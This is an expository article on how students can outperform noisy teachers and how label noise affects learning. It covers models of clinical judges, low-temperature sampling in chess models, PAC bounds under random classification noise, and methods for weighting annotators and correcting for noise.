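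To test the proposal, Goldberg needed a task with known answers. Paul Meehl had collected the personality profiles of 861 psychiatric patients, each with a clear diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, from seven hospitals and clinics. Each profile had 11 scores from a questionnaire called the MMPI. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg ran a linear regression that predicted the ratings from the 11 scores. He used the resulting weights as his model of that psychologist and did not use the true diagnoses to fit them.

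He then compared the validity of judges and models, meaning the correlation of their ratings with the true diagnoses.

| | Validity of judge | Validity of model |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Average over the 29 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Composite of all 29 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

The average gain of 0.03 is small, but 25 of the 29 models beat the judge they were built from, and the other four were less accurate by about 0.01 at most. Overfitting does not explain the result, because 86% of the models still beat their judges when Goldberg fitted them to half of the profiles and tested them on the other half. When he fitted them to only 86 profiles, 72% did. The gain varied between hospitals. In the sample where the psychologists were most accurate, all 29 models beat their judges, but in another the average model was less accurate than its judge by 0.07.

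The composite judge is the average of all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient. A model of the composite was no more accurate than the composite itself. This is expected if models help mainly by removing noise, because averaging 29 ratings had already removed most of it. The composite was also more accurate than the typical model of a single judge, because averaging cancels lasting quirks that differ between psychologists, while a model of one psychologist reproduces that psychologist's quirks. But the composite takes a lot of work, since every psychologist has to rate every patient.

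### The lens-model equation

Goldberg explained his results with an equation that psychologists had developed in the 1960s to study how people combine several pieces of evidence, or cues. The equation compares the linear formula that best predicts the truth from the cues with the one that best predicts the judge's judgments from the same cues.

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

The judge's validity, r_a, is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the truth. R_e is the correlation between the truth and the formula that predicts it, so it measures how predictable the truth is from the cues. R_s is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the formula that predicts them. G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and is high when the judge weights the cues well. C is the correlation between the two formulas' errors, and is positive when the judge has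 some valid insight that a linear formula misses.

A model of the judge follows its own formula perfectly, so its R_s is 1 and the second term disappears. Its validity is

r_m = G·R_e

The model's advantage over the judge is therefore

r_m − r_a = G·R_e·(1 − R_s) − C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

For Goldberg's average judge, G was 0.68, R_e was 0.46, R_s was 0.77 and C was 0.08. Following the formula exactly added about 0.07 to validity and losing the nonlinear insight cost about 0.05, for a net gain of roughly 0.03. For the composite, R_s rose to 0.89 and C to 0.13, so following the formula exactly added only 0.04, while losing the nonlinear insight cost 0.05.

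Noise could explain only part of the psychologists' inaccuracy. The best linear formula fitted to the true diagnoses had a validity of 0.46, while the models of the psychologists averaged 0.31. That gap comes from how the psychologists weighted the scores, because the models copied their weights.

Many psychologists call R_s "consistency", but it differs from self-consistency. Someone who always followed the same nonlinear rule would be perfectly self-consistent and still have an R_s below 1. A linear model removes both random lapses and steady but useless nonlinear habits, and Goldberg's analysis can't separate the two because it used no repeat ratings.

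### Dawes's objection

In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes reviewed a variety of situations in which linear formulas with random weights predicted outcomes better than human judges did, and even better than models of those judges. The weights only needed the right sign, so that a higher test score, for example, always raised the predicted grade. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes later called a linear model "proper" if its weights are the best ones for predicting the outcome, and "improper" if they are chosen another way, such as by making them all equal or taking them from a judge.

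Random weights do well because totals computed from the same cues tend to be similar whatever the weights. If the weights for ten uncorrelated cues are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the weighted total will typically have a correlation of about 0.87 with a total that weights the cues equally. If each pair of cues has a correlation of 0.3, this rises to about 0.97.

Dawes found that random weights do as well as the judge's own. The judge's policy therefore cannot have been especially wise, which undermines the idea that a model beats the judge by recovering a wise policy from noisy ratings. Some of the credit also belongs to whoever chose the cues and worked out whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, because that knowledge about the truth did not come from the judge's ratings.

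The objection is weaker against the claim that consistency itself helps, because even a formula with random weights treats every case the same way. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) compared expert hiring judgements with random weights that stayed the same for all candidates and with completely random weights. Across three datasets covering 847 people, the consistent random weights reliably beat the experts. In two of the datasets, the experts' accuracy was within the range of the completely random weights.

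Removing noise is probably one of several reasons Goldberg's models outperformed the experts they learned from. We can't tell from his results alone how much it contributed, because replacing an expert with a linear formula changes several things at once.

### Later evidence on models of judges

Psychologists call replacing a judge with a model of that judge "bootstrapping", which is unrelated to the statistical method of the same name. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 78 papers and 259 experimental settings. The average validity was 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for models of them. As the lens-model equation implies, models had a larger advantage when the judges were less consistent and the outcome was more predictable. The advantage was smaller when people had to find or assess the cues themselves, perhaps because they used information the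 model lacked.

The gap of 0.09 probably overstates what a user would gain. Karelaia and Hogarth calculated G·R_e from published statistics, and they acknowledge that only new cases can really test a model. Most of the settings were laboratory tasks, which researchers often design without any nonlinear pattern for a person to notice.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, looked for tasks closer to real decisions and left out studies that gave judges feedback. In their 35 studies, models did better than judges on 42 of 52 tasks, by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 for novices but only 0.03 for experts (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.10). Four weather-forecasting tasks showed no gain. Clinicians who estimated IQ from people's responses to inkblots did better than their own models, by 0.14 and 0.17.

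Kaufmann and Wittmann prefer a higher estimate of 0.23, which corrects for measurement error and other distortions in a subset of the tasks. With this correction, experts gained slightly more than novices, so the evidence on expertise is inconsistent. The corrected figure also describes an ideal case with perfect measurement, so 0.07 is the better guide for someone deciding whether to replace a judge.

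### Sampling and temperature

Goldberg's models gave one rating per patient. Modern generative models, such as chatbots, assign a probability to each possible output and usually pick one at random according to those probabilities. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked when such a model can outperform every expert who produced its training data. They proved that it cannot do so if it simply samples from the probabilities it has learned.

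In their setup, there are k experts, and expert i gives answer y to case x with probability f_i(y | x). A randomly chosen expert labels each case, so the training data follow the average of the experts' distributions:

f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y | x)

A student that minimises log loss will learn exactly this average if it has unlimited data. Its expected score is then the average of the experts' expected scores, because an expected score is the sum of the rewards weighted by their probabilities. An average cannot be higher than its largest member, so the student cannot beat the best expert. A student that sampled from the random teacher's distribution would be right 80% of the time, the same as the teacher.

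Developers can change this with a setting called temperature, written τ. In the usual version, the model raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to one. If the student has learned probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 turns them into 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 0.25 into 0.996 and 0.004. As τ approaches zero, the student almost always gives the most probable answer. Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula with the same limit in their proofs.

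Sampling at a very low temperature amounts to taking a vote among the experts, because an answer's average probability is also its expected share of the votes. Suppose two chess players each find the best move in a position 45% of the time, but one otherwise loses a bishop and the other otherwise loses a rook. On average, the best move has a probability of 45% and each blunder has 27.5%. A student trained on both players therefore always plays the best move at low temperature, even though each player blunders more often than not.

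The proof for a single noisy expert uses the same idea. The expert gives the best answer with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks at random from all the possible answers, of which there are |Y|. If there is one best answer, its total probability is

(1 − ρ) + ρ/|Y|

and every other answer has probability ρ/|Y|. The best answer is therefore always the most frequent one as long as ρ is below 1. With 20 legal moves and ρ = 0.9, the best move has a probability of 14.5% and each of the others has 4.5%. A student that always picks the most probable answer is perfect. Since lowering the temperature brings a student's expected score as close to perfect as one likes, there must be some temperature above zero at which it already beats the expert.

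The proof also covers experts who each know one area and guess at random outside it. The non-specialists' guesses spread over all the answers, while the specialist always picks the right one.

Both results depend on errors being spread evenly across the wrong choices. Human chess errors are uneven, because weak players choose tempting bad moves much more often than absurd ones. If most players fall for the same trap, a model trained on their games will make the same mistake at low temperature.

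### Chess models that outplayed their data

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on chess games from Lichess, drawing on an archive of about a billion games. They trained networks with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in a written record of the moves. One network trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and another up to 1500. The networks were not given ratings, the rules or a picture of the board.

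Each network then played 300 games against low levels of the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. By the standard rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score over 90% of the points against one rated 1000. At normal temperature, these two networks did not surpass the players they were trained on. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not become stronger than those players.

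Maia-1100, one of the original Maia models, learned from players rated between 1100 and 1200. *ChessArena* (2025) puts the model's rating at about 1600 on platforms where people play. This rating is a useful check because it does not come from games against Stockfish.

To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games played at low temperature by the network trained on players rated up to 1000. For every move, they drew 100 alternatives from the same network at normal temperature and used Stockfish to compare the chances of winning. The low-temperature moves were better by 2.15 percentage points on average, with small gains in many positions and gains of more than five points in some. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. We would expect this pattern if weak players mostly choose reasonable moves but occasionally blunder,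 and do not all blunder in the same way.

### The role of diversity

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy version of one rated 1500, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. If so, weaker players' mistakes differ enough to cancel out, while stronger players share more of their remaining mistakes. As evidence, they measured how much players' moves varied in positions with more than 100 recorded moves, and found the most variation in the data capped at 1000 and the least in the data capped at 1500.

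The evidence for this explanation is thin. It rests on three networks, and the positions that recur often enough to measure are mostly openings and endgames. Players' moves may also vary because they prefer different good openings, rather than because they make different mistakes. A simpler explanation is that a small network playing without a board can't get much beyond 1500, whatever its data. The first two networks reached about the same level despite learning from players of different strengths, which fits both explanations equally well. Training a much larger network on the same games would help tell them apart.

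An experiment in the same paper gives more direct evidence for the role of diversity. Five simulated experts sorted points into ten classes. Each used the correct linear rule with random but fixed distortions, so every expert was perfectly consistent but wrong in a different way. A student learned from 10,000 labels, each from a randomly chosen expert. When the distortions were large and the temperature was low, the student beat the best of the five. Lasting differences between people can therefore help a student outperform them, just as randomness within one person can, provided that the student learns from all of them.

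Pooling several people's judgments does not guarantee better accuracy than the best individual. Goldberg's composite of 29 psychologists had a validity of 0.35, while the most accurate psychologist reached 0.39. Pooling removed much of the noise, but not the mistakes that the psychologists shared.

Zhang and colleagues also found that several language models answered reading-comprehension questions better at lower temperatures. This shows that denoising helps outside chess, but not that the models surpassed the many people who wrote their training data, because nobody knows how well those people would have answered the questions. The researchers add that denoising is not evidence that a model can find solutions human experts cannot.

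### When the experts share misconceptions

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended this work with simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a fixed share of the facts and held randomly chosen false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on the writings of 100 experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts, answered over 80% of the questions correctly at a temperature of zero. At normal temperature, its accuracy stayed close to 20%. On a typical question, about 20 of the experts agreed on the truth, while the other 80 held many different false beliefs.

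Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions rather than making independent errors, so a simple vote may pick the wrong answer. A model can still do well if people write more about what they know. A misconception that nine people in ten hold can be rare in the training data if the tenth person writes most of the text on the subject. Abreu and colleagues call this skill selection. In their experiments, a model could reach nearly perfect accuracy even when each expert knew just 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about their own subjects.

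Skill selection can work even without a low temperature. Suppose two doctors make yes/no decisions, and each is always right in her own specialty but right only half the time in the other's. On an even mix of cases, each is 75% accurate. If each supplies 90% of the labels in her own specialty, a student that samples from the distribution it learned will be right 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' impossibility proof doesn't apply here, because it assumes that every expert is equally likely to label each case.

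Abreu and colleagues also tested questions that no single expert could answer, because they required combining facts known to different experts. Their model answered 34% of these correctly, compared with 20% for simple shortcuts. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly. This goes beyond denoising, which can only recover answers that some experts already give.

If a developer knows who supplied each label, the labels don't have to count equally in training. Suppose three annotators make independent errors on a yes/no task, and one is right 95% of the time while the other two are right 60% of the time. A majority vote is right only 82% of the time, so the best annotator's labels would be better training data than the group's. *REALM* (2026) presents a method that estimates each annotator's reliability while training a language model. The method did better than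 the usual approach of combining the labels into one answer per case before training.

Another approach uses the model's own answers to correct the labels during training. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) applies it to language models that learn to solve reasoning problems by trial and error. The model attempts each problem several times. If its most common answer becomes steadily more frequent during training, and matches the most common answer from earlier rounds, the method replaces the original label with that answer. This works when the model has learned enough from the correctly labelled problems to solve the mislabelled ones. But if the model is giving the same wrong answer more and more often, the method can replace a correct label with a wrong one.

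## How much extra data does a noisy teacher cost?

To denoise a teacher's labels, a student needs enough of them to identify the teacher's most frequent decisions, and it needs more when the teacher is noisier. Suppose a student must choose between two rules for reading scans, one correct and the other wrong on 10% of scans. If the teacher never errs, the correct rule disagrees with none of the labels and the other rule disagrees with 10%. If random classification noise flips 20% of the labels, the correct rule disagrees with 20% of them and the other rule with 26%. If it flips 40%, they disagree with 40% and 42%. The correct rule still disagrees with fewer labels, but the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to six and then to two.

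In general, a rule with a true error rate of e disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate

η + (1 − 2η)e

Noise therefore multiplies the difference between any two rules by 1 − 2η, just as it shrinks the gaps between models on a noisy test set. Chance also shifts a rate measured on m labels by an amount proportional to 1/√m, so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many labels. As a result, the number of labels the student needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)².

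By this formula, learning from a teacher with η = 0.1 takes about 1.6 times as many labels as learning from one who never errs. The multiplier is 2.8 at η = 0.2, 25 at 0.4 and 2,500 at 0.49. At 0.5, every candidate rule disagrees with half the labels, so no amount of data helps.

### Angluin and Laird's guarantee

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. Their student has a list of N candidate rules, one of them correct, and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen rule's true error rate is below ε if the number of labels m satisfies

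m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

They illustrate the problem with a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller, but occasionally overlooks a stash or accuses an innocent traveller whose luggage a smuggler has used. The official wants to be 98% sure of finding a rule that errs less than 20% of the time. With 1,000 rules to choose from, the formula gives about 1,600 searches at η = 0.2 and 14,400 at η = 0.4.

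These totals are too high. When the labels are perfect (η = 0), the formula still gives 576 searches, but 54 are enough because a single contradiction eliminates a rule. Laird had already calculated a better bound in 1987, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The noise factor can't be improved in the same way. The 2016 paper *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* proves that the number of labels must grow at least in proportion to 1/((1 − 2η)²ε), even for a student with a quantum computer.

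The theorem assumes that the labels have random classification noise, that noise does not affect which cases the student sees, and that the correct rule is on the list. Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. Diochnos points out that random flips preserve the average ranking of the rules even if none of them is perfect. He also shows that letting an adversary cancel any of the random flips does not increase the number of labels the student needs. Difficulty-dependent noise is noise of this kind, so a teacher whose error rate varies from case to case but never exceeds η requires no more labels than one who errs at rate η on every case.

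Finding the best rule can still take too much computation. Angluin and Laird proved that minimising disagreements is NP-complete even for very simple rules, such as "answer yes if these features are all present", so nobody knows a method that is fast on every dataset. A student may therefore need extra labels to make the search manageable. *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Random Classification Noise* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and Kane, 2023) studies rules that separate two classes with a flat boundary and a gap on either side. The number of labels needed in principle grows with 1/ε, but the paper gives evidence that fast algorithms need a number that grows with 1/ε². Cutting the error tenfold would then take a hundred times as many labels instead of ten times as many.

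### When a network can memorise the mistakes

No dataset is large enough to satisfy Angluin and Laird's formula when a neural network is large enough to reproduce any pattern of yes/no labels on its m training cases. Such a network has at least 2^m rules to choose from, so ln N is at least 0.69m, and the right-hand side of the formula grows faster than m. The rule with the fewest disagreements is also no longer the correct one, because the network can copy every mistake in the labels.

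Networks can memorise wrong labels. In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers to near-perfect accuracy on heavily corrupted labels, as *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recounts. But a student trained on many wrong labels can still classify new images accurately. In *Who Said What* (2017), Guan, Gulshan and colleagues trained a small network on 50,000 images of handwritten digits. Its error rate on correctly labelled test images was 1.01% with clean training labels, 2.29% when the researchers changed half of the labels to a random wrong digit, and 8.23% when they changed 80%. They corrupted each label once, before training, so the network could not average several labels of the same image.

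Guan and colleagues used mutual information, which measures how much a label reveals about the truth, to estimate how many of these noisy labels are worth one clean label. A correct label for one of ten equally common digits provides 2.3 nats (a unit of information like the bit), while a label that is wrong 80% of the time provides only 0.044. By this measure, 60,000 noisy labels should be worth about 1,150 clean ones. In practice, the network needed about 1,000 clean labels to do equally well. With half the labels wrong, the same calculation gives only 4.5 noisy labels per clean one. For yes/no labels at η = 0.2, it gives 3.6, while the 1/(1 − 2η)² rule gives 2.8, so both should be treated as approximations.

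In *Reason to Rote* (2025), Du, Mondorf and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of which had wrong answers. After 4,000 training steps, the model gave the right first digit on nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen the right answers to them. Later it memorised the wrong answers, but it still answered new sums almost perfectly. Even then, the researchers could often decode the correct digit from the model's middle layers, and the memorised digit replaced it only near the output.

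Liu and Lu (2026) tested much higher error rates, up to 80%, in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*. Their two-layer networks learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. As the networks grew, accuracy on new sums fell around the size at which they could just fit all the labels, then rose again. With 80% of the labels wrong, a network's answers to new sums were poor, but its weights still contained the correct rule as a set of regular waves. Keeping only the strongest wave in each neuron made the network almost perfect. This step required knowing what the solution to the task looks like, and a method that did not use such knowledge recovered much less.

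The two experiments differ in when the models learned the errors. Du and colleagues' model learned the rule before the mistakes, which is the usual finding and the reason developers often stop training early. Liu and Lu's networks fitted wrong labels slightly faster than correct ones in the first steps, and so did a network they trained on handwritten digits. Liu and Lu attribute this to computing every update from the whole dataset, in which case a wrong label can influence the update more than a correct one. Stopping early is therefore not a safe remedy for every training method.

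The evidence is less clear-cut for language models already trained on large amounts of text. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), researchers flipped some of the labels and further trained three such models to classify reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the models' accuracy in percent.

| Model | Clean labels | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
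| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Qwen2, 0.5 billion | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

All three models tolerated 20% noise fairly well and did much worse at 40%, which is consistent with the steep rise in the formula for extra data. Spelling and grammar mistakes in the reviews made almost no difference. Llama-2 did better with 30% of the labels flipped than with none, and on a question-answering task its score fell from 85.7 to 52.2 at 30% noise, then recovered to 73.9 at 40%. These swings suggest that chance affected individual results. Llama-2 lost the least accuracy at 40%, but with only three models, all from different families, we can't conclude that its size was the reason. Llama-2 is a 2023 model and small by current standards, so the experiment is weak evidence about today's leading systems.

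### A second opinion or a new case?

Someone with a noisy teacher and a limited budget can ask for several labels per case and take a majority vote. At η = 0.2, a majority vote of three lowers the error rate from 20% to 10.4% (a 0.8% chance that all three labels are wrong plus a 9.6% chance that exactly two are). By the formula for extra data, the student then needs 1.6 times as many cases as it would with perfect labels. Each case requires three labels, so the student needs 4.8 times as many labels in total, compared with only 2.8 times as many if each label goes to a new case.

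| Noise rate η | Cases and labels needed, one label each | Error of a majority of three | Cases needed, three labels each | Labels needed, three labels each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.8% | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 10.4% | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 21.6% | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 35.2% | 11.4 | 34.2 |

(All quantities are multiples of what perfect labels would require.)

Voting uses more labels but fewer cases. At η = 0.2, it is cheaper if obtaining a case costs more than about 1.7 times as much as labelling it once. A scan of a rare disease may cost thousands of dollars, and more scans may not be available at any price, while comments from a website are practically free. Consulting the third annotator only when the first two disagree reduces the average to 2.3 labels per case and the total from 4.8 to 3.7. Voting is then cheaper if a case costs more than about 0.8 times as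 much as a label.

*Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for cases where enough annotators vote to make nearly every label correct. The total number of labels grows with 1/(1 − 2η)² whether the student uses votes or single labels, but voting also adds a logarithmic factor. All these figures are based on the assumptions that repeated labels err independently and that new cases are chosen at random, rather than because the model was unsure of them. Voting also doesn't help on cases that the annotators usually get wrong.

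### Learning whom to trust

A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate each annotator's reliability without knowing any correct answers. The method starts with a guess at the true labels, such as the majority votes. It compares each annotator's answers with that guess to build a table of how often the annotator mistakes each class for another. It then uses the tables to make a better guess, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

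With yes/no labels and independent errors, the best weight for the vote of an annotator with error rate η is ln((1 − η)/η). In the earlier example of one annotator who is right 95% of the time and two who are right 60% of the time, the weights are 2.94, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first annotator outvotes the other two combined.

Guan and colleagues tested a more ambitious version on photographs of the retina, which doctors grade on a five-point scale for damage caused by diabetes. Different doctors agreed on only 55.4% of images, and doctors who saw an image a second time repeated their own grade only 70.7% of the time. Fifty-four doctors graded the 126,522 training images and a smaller validation set, but most saw only a small fraction of them.

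The researchers trained one network with 31 outputs, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images and one for all the others combined. Each output learned to predict the grades of its doctor or group, and all the outputs shared the layers that analyse the image. The researchers then froze the network and learned a weight for each output. For every training image, they adjusted the weights so that the weighted predictions for doctors who had not graded it came closer to the grades from those who had.

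To measure accuracy, three retina specialists graded 3,547 test images and discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

| How the network used the doctors' grades | Error rate on test images |
|---|---|
| Average grade for each image | 23.83% |
| Labels re-estimated from each doctor's reliability | 23.74% |
| One output per doctor, averaged equally | 21.86% |
| One output per doctor, with learned weights | 20.58% |

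Re-estimating the labels with a method derived from Dawid and Skene's barely helped, perhaps because few images had enough grades for one doctor's reliability to change the result. Most of the improvement came from keeping the doctors separate during training, before any weighting. Letting the weights vary from image to image did not help further. On the validation images, which ordinary doctors had graded, the best method reduced the error rate only from 9.71% to 9.35%. The benefit of handling noise better may show up mainly when the test labels are more reliable than the training labels, though the two sets of images also came from partly different sources.

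Dawid and Skene's method needs several annotators per case and ignores what the cases look like. Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues removed both limitations in *Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* by learning the error tables and the classifier together. Their network predicts the true class of an image, and each annotator's table converts that prediction into the label the annotator would probably give. This setup alone can't separate the annotators' errors from the network's. If cats are often labelled as dogs, the network may be predicting "cat" correctly while the tables account for the annotators' mistakes, or it may be wrongly predicting "dog" while the tables show no mistakes.

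Tanno and colleagues resolved the ambiguity by favouring the error tables that make annotators as inaccurate as the labels allow. They proved that this recovers the true tables if, averaged across annotators, each label goes to members of its own class more often than to members of any other. In one experiment, four simulated annotators were right only 45% of the time on average, and one of them systematically mixed up the class names. The method still recovered their error tables from a single label per image. But it assumes that an annotator's mistakes depend only on the true class, which is doubtful when some images are much harder than others.

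### Correcting the loss for a known noise rate

If the noise rate is known, a developer can change the loss, the penalty that training minimises, so that wrong labels cancel out on average. Aslam and Decatur (1994), in *Improved Noise-Tolerant Learning and Generalized Statistical Queries*, proved a formula for recovering a clean average from noisy yes/no labels. Applied to a loss L, it becomes

corrected loss = [(1 − η)·L(given label) − η·L(opposite label)] / (1 − 2η)

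At η = 0.2, this is 1.33 times the loss on the given label minus 0.33 times the loss on the opposite one. Suppose the loss is 0 when an answer matches the label and 1 when it doesn't. For a student that answers correctly, the corrected loss is −0.33 when the given label is right, which happens 80% of the time, and 1.33 when it is wrong, so the average is exactly 0. For a student that answers incorrectly, the average is 1. Perfect labels would give the same two averages.

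The correction does not make the labels more informative. Corrected losses spread over a range 1/(1 − 2η) times as wide as ordinary ones, so averaging out the extra variation takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many labels, the same factor as before. With random classification noise on a yes/no task, a student trained without the correction would also rank the rules in the right order. The correction matters more when the student has to output accurate probabilities, or when the teacher errs more in one direction than the other.

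Suppose a cautious doctor misses 10% of tumours and raises a false alarm on 60% of healthy patients. Her most frequent decision is "tumour" for everyone, so a student that copies it can't tell sick patients from healthy ones. But if the developer knows both rates, a student trained on her individual labels can learn to separate the scans she flags 90% of the time from those she flags 60% of the time, and so outperform her.

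Subtracting a loss is risky with networks that can memorise their training data. Log loss has no upper limit, so a network can lower the corrected loss on a training case indefinitely by becoming ever more certain of the given label. Many developers instead apply the noise to the model's prediction, as Tanno and colleagues do with their tables. If the model gives a probability q that the true answer is "yes", the predicted probability of a "yes" label is (1 − η)q + η(1 − q). They train this second probability to match the labels, and the loss can't fall below zero.

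Either way, someone has to estimate the noise rate. Angluin and Laird showed that the student can do this from the noisy labels alone, because the correct rule disagrees with them at exactly the rate η. But if the correct rule is not on the list, the estimate mixes the student's own errors with the teacher's, and a network that memorises the labels will give an estimate of zero. Repeat labels or a small set of carefully checked cases give safer estimates. Correcting for noise with a poor estimate can increase the model's error. When Guan and colleagues corrected for the doctors' errors, using the average grade as a stand-in for the truth, the test error of their unweighted 31-output network rose from 21.86% to 22.76%.

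### Training on the spread of answers

A majority vote also discards the difference between a unanimous decision and a close one. At η = 0.2, a unanimous vote of three is right 98.5% of the time, while a two-to-one vote is right only 80% of the time. Soft labels keep this difference by using the vote shares as the target, such as two thirds "yes" and one third "no". With log loss, this gives the same result as training on all three labels separately. Soft labels lose only the record of who gave which answer. That loss can matter, since the method that did worst in the retina experiment was trained on averaged grades.

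Some noisy labels don't increase the amount of data a student needs. Suppose that 70% of patients whose scans look a certain way have a tumour, and that a doctor calls such scans tumours 70% of the time. Her label will contradict the biopsy on 42% of these scans. But for a student trained only on scans and labels, her labels are indistinguishable from biopsy results, because both are "tumour" 70% of the time. In *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification*, Ahfock and McLachlan (2021) proved that labels drawn from the true class probabilities in this way are exactly as useful for training as the true labels. In their simulated example, 24% of the labels were wrong. Under random classification noise, that error rate would multiply the amount of data needed by 3.7.

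The two results are compatible because they describe different kinds of task. Angluin and Laird assume that the features of a case determine the answer, so flipped labels only make learning harder. In Ahfock and McLachlan's model, the features leave some doubt about the answer, and the annotators' errors reflect that doubt, so the annotators would make no errors if the features determined the answer.

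Several such labels can even be better than one true label, since a biopsy says only whether this patient had a tumour, while ten doctors' opinions say something about how common tumours are among similar patients. Real annotators don't know the exact probabilities, so Ahfock and McLachlan added a parameter, α₀, that is larger the closer a group's judgement comes to them. For a standard statistical classifier called logistic regression, m labels per case are then worth

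m(1 + α₀)/(m + α₀)

true labels. They estimated α₀ at about 5.5 for seven clinicians who had judged from colonoscopy videos whether 76 growths were malignant. The formula makes the seven opinions worth about 3.6 laboratory results, and no number of similar clinicians could be worth more than 6.5. The estimate is rough, with a confidence interval for α₀ of 3.3 to 11.7.

They also simulated annotators for a breast cancer dataset. With 50 training cases, the true labels gave an average test error of 13.3%, and five simulated labels per case gave between 9.5% and 11.6%, depending on α₀. The improvement was smaller than the formula predicts. At α₀ = 10, for example, five labels were worth 1.75 true ones instead of the predicted 3.67.

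The model's main weakness is that it can't represent a bad group of annotators. The formula never gives a value below one, however small α₀ is, even though Ahfock and McLachlan acknowledge experiments in which several noisy labels were worth less than one true label. They also assume that annotators have similar skill and that difficulty is the only source of error. That may describe a radiologist hesitating over an ambiguous scan, but it leaves out errors caused by fatigue, such as missing an obvious tumour at the end of a long shift.

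## Does it matter which mistakes the teacher makes, or only whether they are random?

The random teacher and the fixed-error teacher are both right 80% of the time, yet the random teacher's student can become perfect while a copy of the fixed-error teacher stays at 80%. A student's agreement with its teacher depends mostly on whether the teacher's errors are random, and much less on which cases they fall on, since a student can match the fixed-error teacher whichever 20 kinds of case that teacher gets wrong. This does not always hold for the student's accuracy against the truth.

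Two more invented teachers, also right 80% of the time, show where the rule fails. The hesitant teacher errs 45% of the time on 40 of the 100 kinds of case and 3.3% of the time on the other 60. The misled teacher errs 60% of the time on 30 kinds and 2.9% of the time on the other 70. Both teachers' errors are random. In the table, each student gives its teacher's most frequent answer to each case.

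| Teacher | Teacher's self-consistency | Student's agreement with the teacher | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 68% | 80% | 100% |
| Hesitant | 76% | 80% | 100% |
| Misled | 82% | 86% | 70% |
| Fixed-error | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The hesitant teacher is right more often than wrong on every kind of case, so its student can still become perfect. The misled teacher is usually wrong on 30 kinds of case, so its student is less accurate than the teacher, as with the doctor who usually misread hard scans. The misled teacher's student is even less accurate than the student of the fixed-error teacher, whose errors are not random at all.

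So the pattern of mistakes matters when the teacher is wrong more often than right on some cases. For yes/no decisions, a teacher who is right 80% of the time can produce a denoised student with any accuracy from just over 60% to 100%. The low end comes from a teacher who errs slightly more than half the time on almost 40% of cases and never errs on the rest. A student that sampled its answers from the teacher's distribution would be 80% accurate with all four teachers, so denoising causes this spread.

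The pattern of mistakes also affects how many labels a student needs. Suppose the student learns each kind of case separately by majority vote. To be 99% sure of the right answer for a kind, it needs 13 labels from the random teacher, but more than 500 from the hesitant teacher if the kind is one of the 40 hard ones. With 25 labels per kind, the hesitant teacher's student would be about 88% accurate and the random teacher's almost perfect.

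*Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulated a learner that combined its own experience with an expert's past decisions. When the expert's errors were spread evenly over the wrong choices, the expert was at worst no help. But if the errors were choices that would have been best in a different world, an expert who erred often enough left the learner worse off than it would have been alone.

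### Errors that are easy to imitate

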